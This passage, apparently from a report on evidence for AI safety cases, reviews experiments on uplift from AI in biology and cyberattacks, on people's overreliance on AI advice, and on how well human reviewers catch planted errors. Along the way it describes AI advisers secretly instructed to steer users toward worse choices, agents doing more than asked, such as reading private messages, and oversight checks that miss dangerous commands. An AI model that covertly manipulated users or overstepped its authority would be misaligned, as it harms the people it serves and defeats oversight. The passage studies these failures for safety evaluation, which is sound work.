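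Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards barely hindered anyone, because 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. This figure is based on what participants wrote about their work, so it may miss those who met a refusal, reworded the question and carried on. The participants were also answering test questions, which a model may treat differently from a request for help with a weapon. The figure suggests that ordinary refusals did not stop determined novices in 2025, but it does not measure how often the safeguards failed.

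### Why people gain less at the bench

Both large trials used models of about the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain much of the gap. The kind of work probably explains more. A participant in an on-screen test can often get the mark by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory they still have to carry it out over several days, with unfamiliar equipment and without ruining the sample. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* draws a similar contrast between computer security and biology, since an AI system can write and run an attack on a computer by itself, while harm from biology requires someone to do physical work.

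Some of that work is hard to learn from text. Hong and colleagues mention keeping a sample sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and suggest that videos may teach these skills better than written instructions. That would fit the popularity of YouTube in both groups. At Los Alamos, an early version of the study used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to fix the problem, although volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

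Novices also have trouble getting useful information from a model. Specialists write most biology tests for models and phrase the questions precisely, whereas a beginner may not know which question to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work to the model. Some participants hardly used the models, while others used 1.4 million tokens (word fragments). Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

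The models may have had little more to offer for manual work, which would explain that last result, or a four-hour introduction to AI tools may not have been enough to teach people to use them well. Hong and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations. If the second is right, better training or a friendlier product could raise uplift without any change to the model, so a developer could not count on uplift staying low until the models improved. For this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

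*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and check the answers. Hong and colleagues found no significant effect of earlier biology experience in the cell task, but nearly all their participants had very little. A developer that tests only beginners may therefore miss the users the model would help most.

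### How faults in a trial hide uplift

Faults in a drug trial, such as patients who forget their pills, usually make the drug look less effective, so the company that sells it has good reason to prevent them. An AI developer has the opposite incentive, because a careless uplift trial usually makes the model look safer.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers should report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The first version mainly covers sets of test questions. Its appendix on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who have run them, describes several ways they go wrong and recommends what researchers should disclose.

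Participants in the control group can use the product under test at home, or get its advice second-hand from a friend in the other group. Any help they get from AI shrinks the measured difference. Hong and colleagues forbade participants to study the tasks outside sessions and asked them afterwards about their use of AI. Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional use, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. The true number could be higher, since people may not admit to breaking a rule.

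Weak incentives are another problem, because the attackers in a misuse argument are persistent, while a volunteer on an hourly wage may stop trying when the work becomes frustrating. McCaslin and colleagues recommend fair pay with bonuses for progress, but bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour with a bonus for completing the protocol. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the participants in the written tasks an hourly rate with no reward for performance. They regard this as a protection against cheating, but it also gave those participants less reason to keep working on a hard question, with or without a model.

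Participants may also use the model poorly. Many of McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees had seen model groups use AI less than the researchers expected, though some had seen people rely on it so much that they forgot about the internet. Training helps, but if only the model group receives it, that group may learn some biology from the training, which would exaggerate the uplift. Hong and colleagues avoided this by training everyone before assigning groups and by using general examples.

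Giving people several models may improve their results, because they can check one model's answer against another's. But it also means that neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues can say how much any single company's model contributed, which is the figure a company's own safety case needs.

Participants drawn from a single workplace, as at Los Alamos, may be more technically skilled than the attackers in question and may know one another well enough to share tips. In a shared laboratory, one person's contaminated equipment can spoil another's work. McCaslin and colleagues do not claim that researchers can prevent all these problems, but ask them to report whom they recruited and how, what each group could use, whether safeguards were on, how they watched for cheating, and how large an effect the trial could have detected.

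### Small trials before a release

Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that a laboratory trial takes weeks or months to prepare and run, so developers cannot run one before every release. Developers instead ask small groups to write plans, which experts grade. Many of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed considered these written exercises highly dubious as stand-ins for a real attack.

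These trials have nevertheless influenced decisions. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2025 trials with Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the company's stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such trials can be valuable, but note that the results are of limited use to outsiders who cannot examine the method.

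Anthropic ran a trial in which participants wrote virology protocols using Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) introduces as its most capable model to date. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the card, reports that people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The control group averaged 27% of the available marks.

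Anthropic judges these results against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The notes in *CB Threat Models* record Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview fell short of the higher threshold, partly because it could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert.

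In June 2026 the company had to make the same judgement about Claude Mythos 5, which it also sells with extra safeguards as Claude Fable 5. The system card for these models describes several small exercises, for which Anthropic used an early version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests:

- Seven chemists with doctorates worked on a chemical weapon scenario with the model, and three did so with only the internet. Participants described the uplift as moderate.
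- Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and a skilled AI user, planned a biological attack on paper. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but graders found critical gaps in every plan.

The most worrying result came from an exercise that had a beneficial aim and used the final version of the model. Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent experts estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

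Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only six teams, a random ranking would put non-specialist teams in the top two places one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how either kind of biologist would have done without it. The estimate in working days is the graders' opinion.

Anthropic could not say with full confidence that Mythos 5 had reached the lower threshold, but treated it as if it had and applied the matching protections. It judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It therefore gave Fable 5 new filters that block advanced biology questions and pass them to an older model, and offered the full biological abilities only to vetted users. Anthropic goes further in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, saying that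 Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find elsewhere.

Small trials are enough to justify adding safeguards, because a false alarm mainly inconveniences legitimate researchers. They give much weaker support for concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold. The judgement about the higher threshold is a conclusion of this kind, though Anthropic's extra filters partly compensate for the uncertainty.

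When the company repeated the crop exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the ranking reversed, with two specialist teams narrowly outscoring three teams without specialists. However, graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. In separate tests, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them forward. Its science fellows found they needed their subject knowledge to get useful answers.

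Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was comparable to Mythos 5 and might cross the lower threshold. The human exercises it describes for Mythos 5.1 had no group working without the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also objects that Anthropic has developed no new automated tests for the higher threshold since at least late May, which makes the judgement depend more on these exercises.

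Reflection, another AI developer, chose a different comparison. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus with help from either Reflection's own model, Beam, or a rival model, Kimi K3. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Reflection wanted to estimate Beam's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a world that already has other models, and used the result as one input to its decision about Beam's release.

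Reflection admits that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant's score was an outlier, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. A comparison between two models cannot support that conclusion, because both might help much more than the internet does. Marginal risk is also a weak basis for release decisions because, if every developer measures itself against the others, each can truthfully say it adds little while the help available to an attacker keeps growing.

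### Trials in cybersecurity

In computer security, the substitute task can closely resemble the real one, since breaking into a test network takes much the same skills as breaking into a company's. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned to test whether AI helps non-expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted security challenges, with access to AI assigned at random.

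The uplift was not statistically significant. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) recall in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that participants struggled even with AI and almost never solved the harder challenges. As in the biology trials, people with little skill seem to have had difficulty getting results from a capable model.

Data from a contest run by the training company Hack The Box fit that explanation. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, but less skilled teams did worse with AI. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

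Users need much less skill when an AI agent does the work itself. After the RAND trial, Sperisen and colleagues compared AI agents with people and concluded that the AI available in April 2026 put offensive cyber capabilities within reach of far more people than 2025 models had, including people without special expertise. The last participants in the original trial had finished only three months earlier.

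## Experiments on whether people follow AI advice they should question

Uplift trials measure what people gain from a model's help. A safety case also has to cover how people respond to bad help, because a wrong answer usually does damage only if somebody acts on it. Researchers study this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, often deliberately, and recording what they do.

### Overreliance and underreliance as rates

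Suppose engineers at the payments firm ask the coding agent 1,000 times whether a piece of borrowed code is secure. The fictitious figures below assume, as in the earlier example, that the agent is wrong 2% of the time and engineers accept 60% of its wrong answers.

| | Engineer accepts | Engineer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | 882 | 98 | 980 |
| Agent is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |

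The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The underreliance rate is the share of right answers that they reject, here 98 of 980, or 10%. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones, which the engineers do for 890 of the 1,000 answers.

That overall score of 89% is a poor guide to safety. An engineer who accepted every answer unread would score 98% and let all 20 wrong answers through. As the agent improves, accepting everything unread scores even higher, so a safety case has to state the two rates separately.

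The share of advice that people accept also doesn't show, on its own, whether they defer too much. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its recommendation in 395 of 499 cases (79%), and 96% of the diagnoses they adopted were right. When they rejected the recommendation, only 32% of their final diagnoses were right, so they probably rejected its advice too often.

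People can also agree with a wrong answer without having relied on it, because some cases mislead both doctors and software. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw an AI's wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI's suggestions were hidden from physicians, they still made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference was not statistically significant.

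The figure a developer needs depends on its claim. The 57% indicates how often a wrong suggestion ends in a wrong diagnosis. The gap of about 17 points is an estimate of how much of that error the AI caused, and a trial without a control group can't provide it.

### Automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias, or trusting a machine over one's own judgement, to aviation research. Its clearest estimate of this bias comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

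The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The simulated product used in the experiment made far more errors than a hospital would probably tolerate, so these figures do not transfer directly to real products.

Clinicians also sometimes reject AI advice they should follow. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists, yet access to its predictions did not improve their average performance, partly because they often overrode its confident predictions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found overreliance or a related bias in ten of them. Other studies in the review found that clinicians dismissed alerts, or that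 their trust collapsed after they saw errors, even when the AI was performing as well as expected. Because the results are so mixed, a developer has to measure the reliance rate for its own product and users instead of using a general one.

### Physicians with a failing AI

An AI system that has worked for months may suddenly start to fail, perhaps because of a software fault or a change in the patients it is used on. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice. The 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced physicians) each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. They had help from an AI that they were told had been 96% accurate in testing.

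The researchers edited the AI's recommendations to make them less reliable with each block of recordings. Nine of the ten recommendations were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, participants also saw an image from a different recording than the one they were hearing, which should have been a further hint that something was wrong.

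Participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block, which was worse than the AI alone, and 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the 42% of sounds that participants misclassified were the ones where they accepted its recommendation.

They would have made only some of these mistakes without the AI. Half of the participants had to classify each heart sound before they saw the recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly from block to block. From the second block onwards, the final answers were less accurate than these first answers, because participants switched from correct answers to the AI's incorrect recommendations.

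Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants also lost confidence in their own judgement, although it had not become worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

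This weakens any hospital safety case that relies on the physician to protect against a faulty system. But the setting was artificial. The AI's performance declined quickly and always in the same order, and physicians with a real patient would have more information to check its advice against. They would also be more tired and hurried, and a real fault might be harder to notice than an AI that is always wrong. Each participant worked through one session, so the trial can't show how people rely on a system after months of good results.

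### Choices without a right answer

Measuring the overreliance rate requires a known right answer, but much expert work consists of choices that competent people would make differently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tests this assumption.

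Fifty professional analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate from data how much an advisory programme had raised productivity at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend either extending the programme to every farm or ending it. They made four decisions about method along the way, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs.

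Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each of these decisions and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, whereas independent choices would have matched it about half the time. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that even analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed.

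The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. The agent's preference made the matching recommendation 17 percentage points more likely, and chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 7% of the time. But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. In an analysis outside their main plan, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the agent's preferences on those decisions alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation.

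The analysts' accounts of their work rarely showed this influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. The Transmitter describes a similar result from before AI agents existed. A listed price influenced experienced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

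Accepting the agent's choice was not overreliance in the usual sense, because both options were defensible and the analysts' decisions can't be scored as right or wrong. Researchers can still measure the agent's influence, because a coin flip decided which option it favoured. If the analysts had decided for themselves, their choices would not have depended on the flip. The more their choices varied with it, the greater the agent's influence.

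That influence is not necessarily harmful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the analyses with AI were faster to complete. A company might sensibly accept some influence in return for fewer mistakes.

The influence matters most when a safety case counts the expert as an independent check. The earlier calculation about two reviewers assumed that their misses were independent, but two analysts who consult the same agent may well make the same choices for the same reasons. When it had no instructions to favour an option, the agent in this trial picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Many teams using one model could therefore appear to agree independently when they had mostly followed the same advice.

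The trial has several limits. Herdagdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan so that they could not later pick the analysis with the most striking result, but they did so after the first 17 participants had begun. The late registration is unlikely to explain an effect as large as the one on the four method decisions, but it is a stronger reason for caution about the final recommendation. The agent also had instructions to argue for one side, unlike an ordinary agent. The trial used only one task, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis.

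A smaller study suggests that people who hand over more of the work may understand it less. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result. An operator that judges its staff by how much they complete would discourage the checking that a safety case depends on.

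### Advisers with a hidden aim

The agent in the analysts' trial argued honestly. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers had secret instructions to steer people towards a worse option. The 233 participants considered decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. They rated four options, one designed to be the best, then consulted an adviser and rated the options again.

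These advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Advisers given established techniques of influence were not reliably more persuasive. In the financial decisions, most participants called the dishonest advisers helpful (86.8% and 78.9% for the two kinds, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser). A developer therefore can't use high satisfaction ratings as evidence that people rely on its model appropriately.

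The choices were hypothetical, so people might be more careful with their own money. Even so, the result suggests that if the safety case's module about the model wrongly claims that the model has no hidden aims, the developer should not expect users to notice.

### Members of the public with medical symptoms

A person using a chatbot at home usually knows less about medicine than a physician and has nobody to check the result. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two descriptions of a medical problem. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they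 normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

Working alone from the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

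The exchange between person and model broke down in two places. First, people often left out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. This probably explains why the models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations.

Comparing these figures with the final answers suggests that in about three conversations in ten, the model named a relevant condition but the participant left it out of their answer. This is underreliance in the table's terms, but it is hard to blame the participants. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% were right, so participants had to pick out the good ones without medical knowledge. One participant accepted an answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

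The models were inconsistent as well. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A person who followed the second piece of advice in real life might have died.

Bean and colleagues also tested the models in two ways without human participants, and neither predicted how well people would do with them. Models could score above 80% on relevant medical exam questions when people using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. Tests on simulated users therefore give a developer little evidence of how real people would do with its model's medical advice.

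The trial ran in 2024, and current models are far more capable. They might ask better questions and make fewer wrong suggestions, which would address both breakdowns. But a better model might not help people as much as its test scores imply, so the developer would need to repeat the trial with its own product. The participants also only imagined their symptoms, without the fear or pain that might have made them more or less careful.

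### Emotional reliance

People can also depend on a chatbot for company, in which case there may be no wrong advice to reject. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether it communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any subject the participant liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that resembles an addiction.

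People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. Users of the voice versions at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

The researchers randomised the type of chatbot but not how much people used it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether four weeks without one would have left them better off. A developer could use the results to choose between a voice and a text product. To claim that its product does not make users lonelier, it would need a control group without a chatbot, and probably a separate analysis of the heaviest users, whose results an average would hide.

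### Measures against overreliance

Schlicker and colleagues had some participants classify heart sounds before seeing the AI's recommendation. This tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they can use the AI's answer. The researchers had good reason to expect it to work, since Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had reported in 2021 that such methods can reduce overreliance.

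Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not improve accuracy here. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, and those who saw the recommendation first were right 65% of the time. With 24 people in each group, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time, so the trial is not good evidence that answering first reduced accuracy. The trial also gives no evidence that answering first helped, and the extra step takes time.

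*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. An explanation can supply a reader's whole line of reasoning, so delaying it may help more than delaying a label, such as the "normal" or "abnormal" that the AI gave each recording in the heart sound trial.

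The analysts' trial gives another reason not to expect too much from having people think first. In 77% of the decisions, according to KIberblick, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, so requiring analysts to decide first would have changed most of the conversations. But analysts who already had a position usually abandoned it when the agent disagreed. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for the expert's view before giving its own, or present the best argument for every option, but the trial tested neither idea. The second seems more promising, because the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and the analysts often did not ask.

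*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites two studies in which people's reliance stayed the same after researchers added explanations, which give people something to check, or fitted the AI into the normal workflow. Any such measure needs testing for both kinds of error, because a warning that makes people suspicious of every answer would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

Schlicker and colleagues would give part of the job to someone other than the physician. A hospital or developer can monitor the AI's output across thousands of patients and notice, for example, that it has started labeling far more recordings as abnormal. A physician who sees a few patients a day is unlikely to notice the pattern. For the payments firm, this would mean tracking how often the agent's security answers later turn out to be wrong, rather than relying on each engineer to notice that the agent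 has become less reliable.

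## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch planted errors

To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know which items are bad. Ordinary work records rarely show this, because an error that every reviewer misses may stay hidden until it does damage. Researchers therefore plant known bad items in a reviewer's work and count how many the reviewer catches.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed a cancer, to the normal queue of 14 radiologists. The images carried invented names, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a test. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%).

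Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 images in one session of about three hours and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work. About 1% of the images showed cancer during the nine months, compared with half in the session. A hospital that had run only the session would have reported a catch rate of 88% for a service that was catching 70%. The radiologists also knew in the session that no patient depended on their answers, but Evans and colleagues think this would, if anything, have made them less careful.

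### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

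Researchers have several explanations for why people miss rare targets. People who rarely find anything may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, or no longer look for the right features. Their minds may also wander, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded was the main cause after an experiment with 60 people, reported in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Some of this is sensible, since a person who seldom meets a real threat is usually right to assume that the next odd shape is harmless.

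A realistic test therefore has to keep errors rare, which takes a lot of reviewer time. If the payments firm plants the 299 errors needed to support a miss rate below 1% at a rate of one per 100 changes, its reviewers have to read about 29,900 changes. At 40 changes a day, that is nearly 750 days of work for one person. Planting an error in every second change would cut this to 15 days, but reviewers would probably catch a larger share of the errors than they would in normal work.

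Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. They found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T and gave feedback on each. When students searched for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. If the payments firm planted only leaked passwords, its reviewers might get better at spotting leaked passwords while the firm learned little about how well they catch other errors.

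Many airports already test their baggage screeners continually with planted threats. Their X-ray machines project a fake gun or explosive into the image of a passenger's bag and immediately tell the screener that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports an average catch rate of 88% at one European airport. The researchers also studied how often the projected images looked unrealistic, which matters because a fake that looks pasted in is easier to find than a real weapon.

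### One dangerous command per tester

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) explains that people who supervise coding agents have to check both the code an agent writes and the actions it takes while writing it, such as running commands or opening files. Reading the finished code may not reveal a harmful action, because the action's effects need not appear there. Permission prompts can reveal it, but they have a known weakness called approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many prompts stop reading them closely.

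Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a planted-error test of these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

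The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated check that decides in the user's place, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only a small part of the result, because testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline either. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the number of prompts before the planted one. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who approved things quickly all along.

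The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, and may reasonably have assumed that nothing in it could do harm. Developers working on their own projects might be more careful. But they would also see dangerous commands much less often than once per session, and the prevalence effect suggests that they would therefore miss more of them. The test cannot show whether developers would catch more or less than 13.6% of dangerous commands in their own work, though they would have to catch far more to match the automated check.

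Anthropic was also testing a feature it was about to make the default. It published the result on 7 August 2026 and switched new sessions on several Claude Code plans to auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic does not say who wrote the dangerous commands. If they resembled the kinds of command the check was built to block, the comparison would favour the check. The study also does not report how often the check blocked safe commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

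Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for an earlier version of the check. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for the company's staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that replacing careful manual approval with the check is arguably a step backwards.

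### Agents that do more than the user asked

The testers judged commands that were obviously dangerous. Actions that look helpful but that nobody requested are harder to judge. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, including reading private messages and buying an airport lounge pass.

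People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. For a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so the trial gives no sign that cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 made people more attentive. But the session took only about 11 minutes, which may be too short for approval fatigue to develop.

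A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule. Their blocking rate for excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. Part of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so its results are less certain. Some of the planted errors were also debatable. For example, most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome.

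### Hidden defects in AI-written code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted errors in the code itself. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks in two, and visibly failed the checks in the other two. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not prove the code was right.

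Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first three tasks. They then saw how their solutions had actually performed, and fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the last three. The feedback may have made them more suspicious, but they also had more practice by then, and the experiment had no group without feedback to separate the two explanations.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an operator learns little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. The time participants spent was a better sign of whether they had caught the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went on the repair.

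More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results suggest that an operator should choose reviewers for their programming skill rather than their experience with AI agents.

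Participants seemed to pay closer attention only briefly after a visible failure. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failed checks, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came between the two, they fixed it in one of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks differed considerably in difficulty, so this is only a hypothesis to test.

Two-thirds of the tasks in this experiment began with faulty code. If the prevalence effect applies to code review as it does to mammograms, reviewers whose agent is nearly always right would catch fewer silent defects than these participants did.

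### AI help for reviewers

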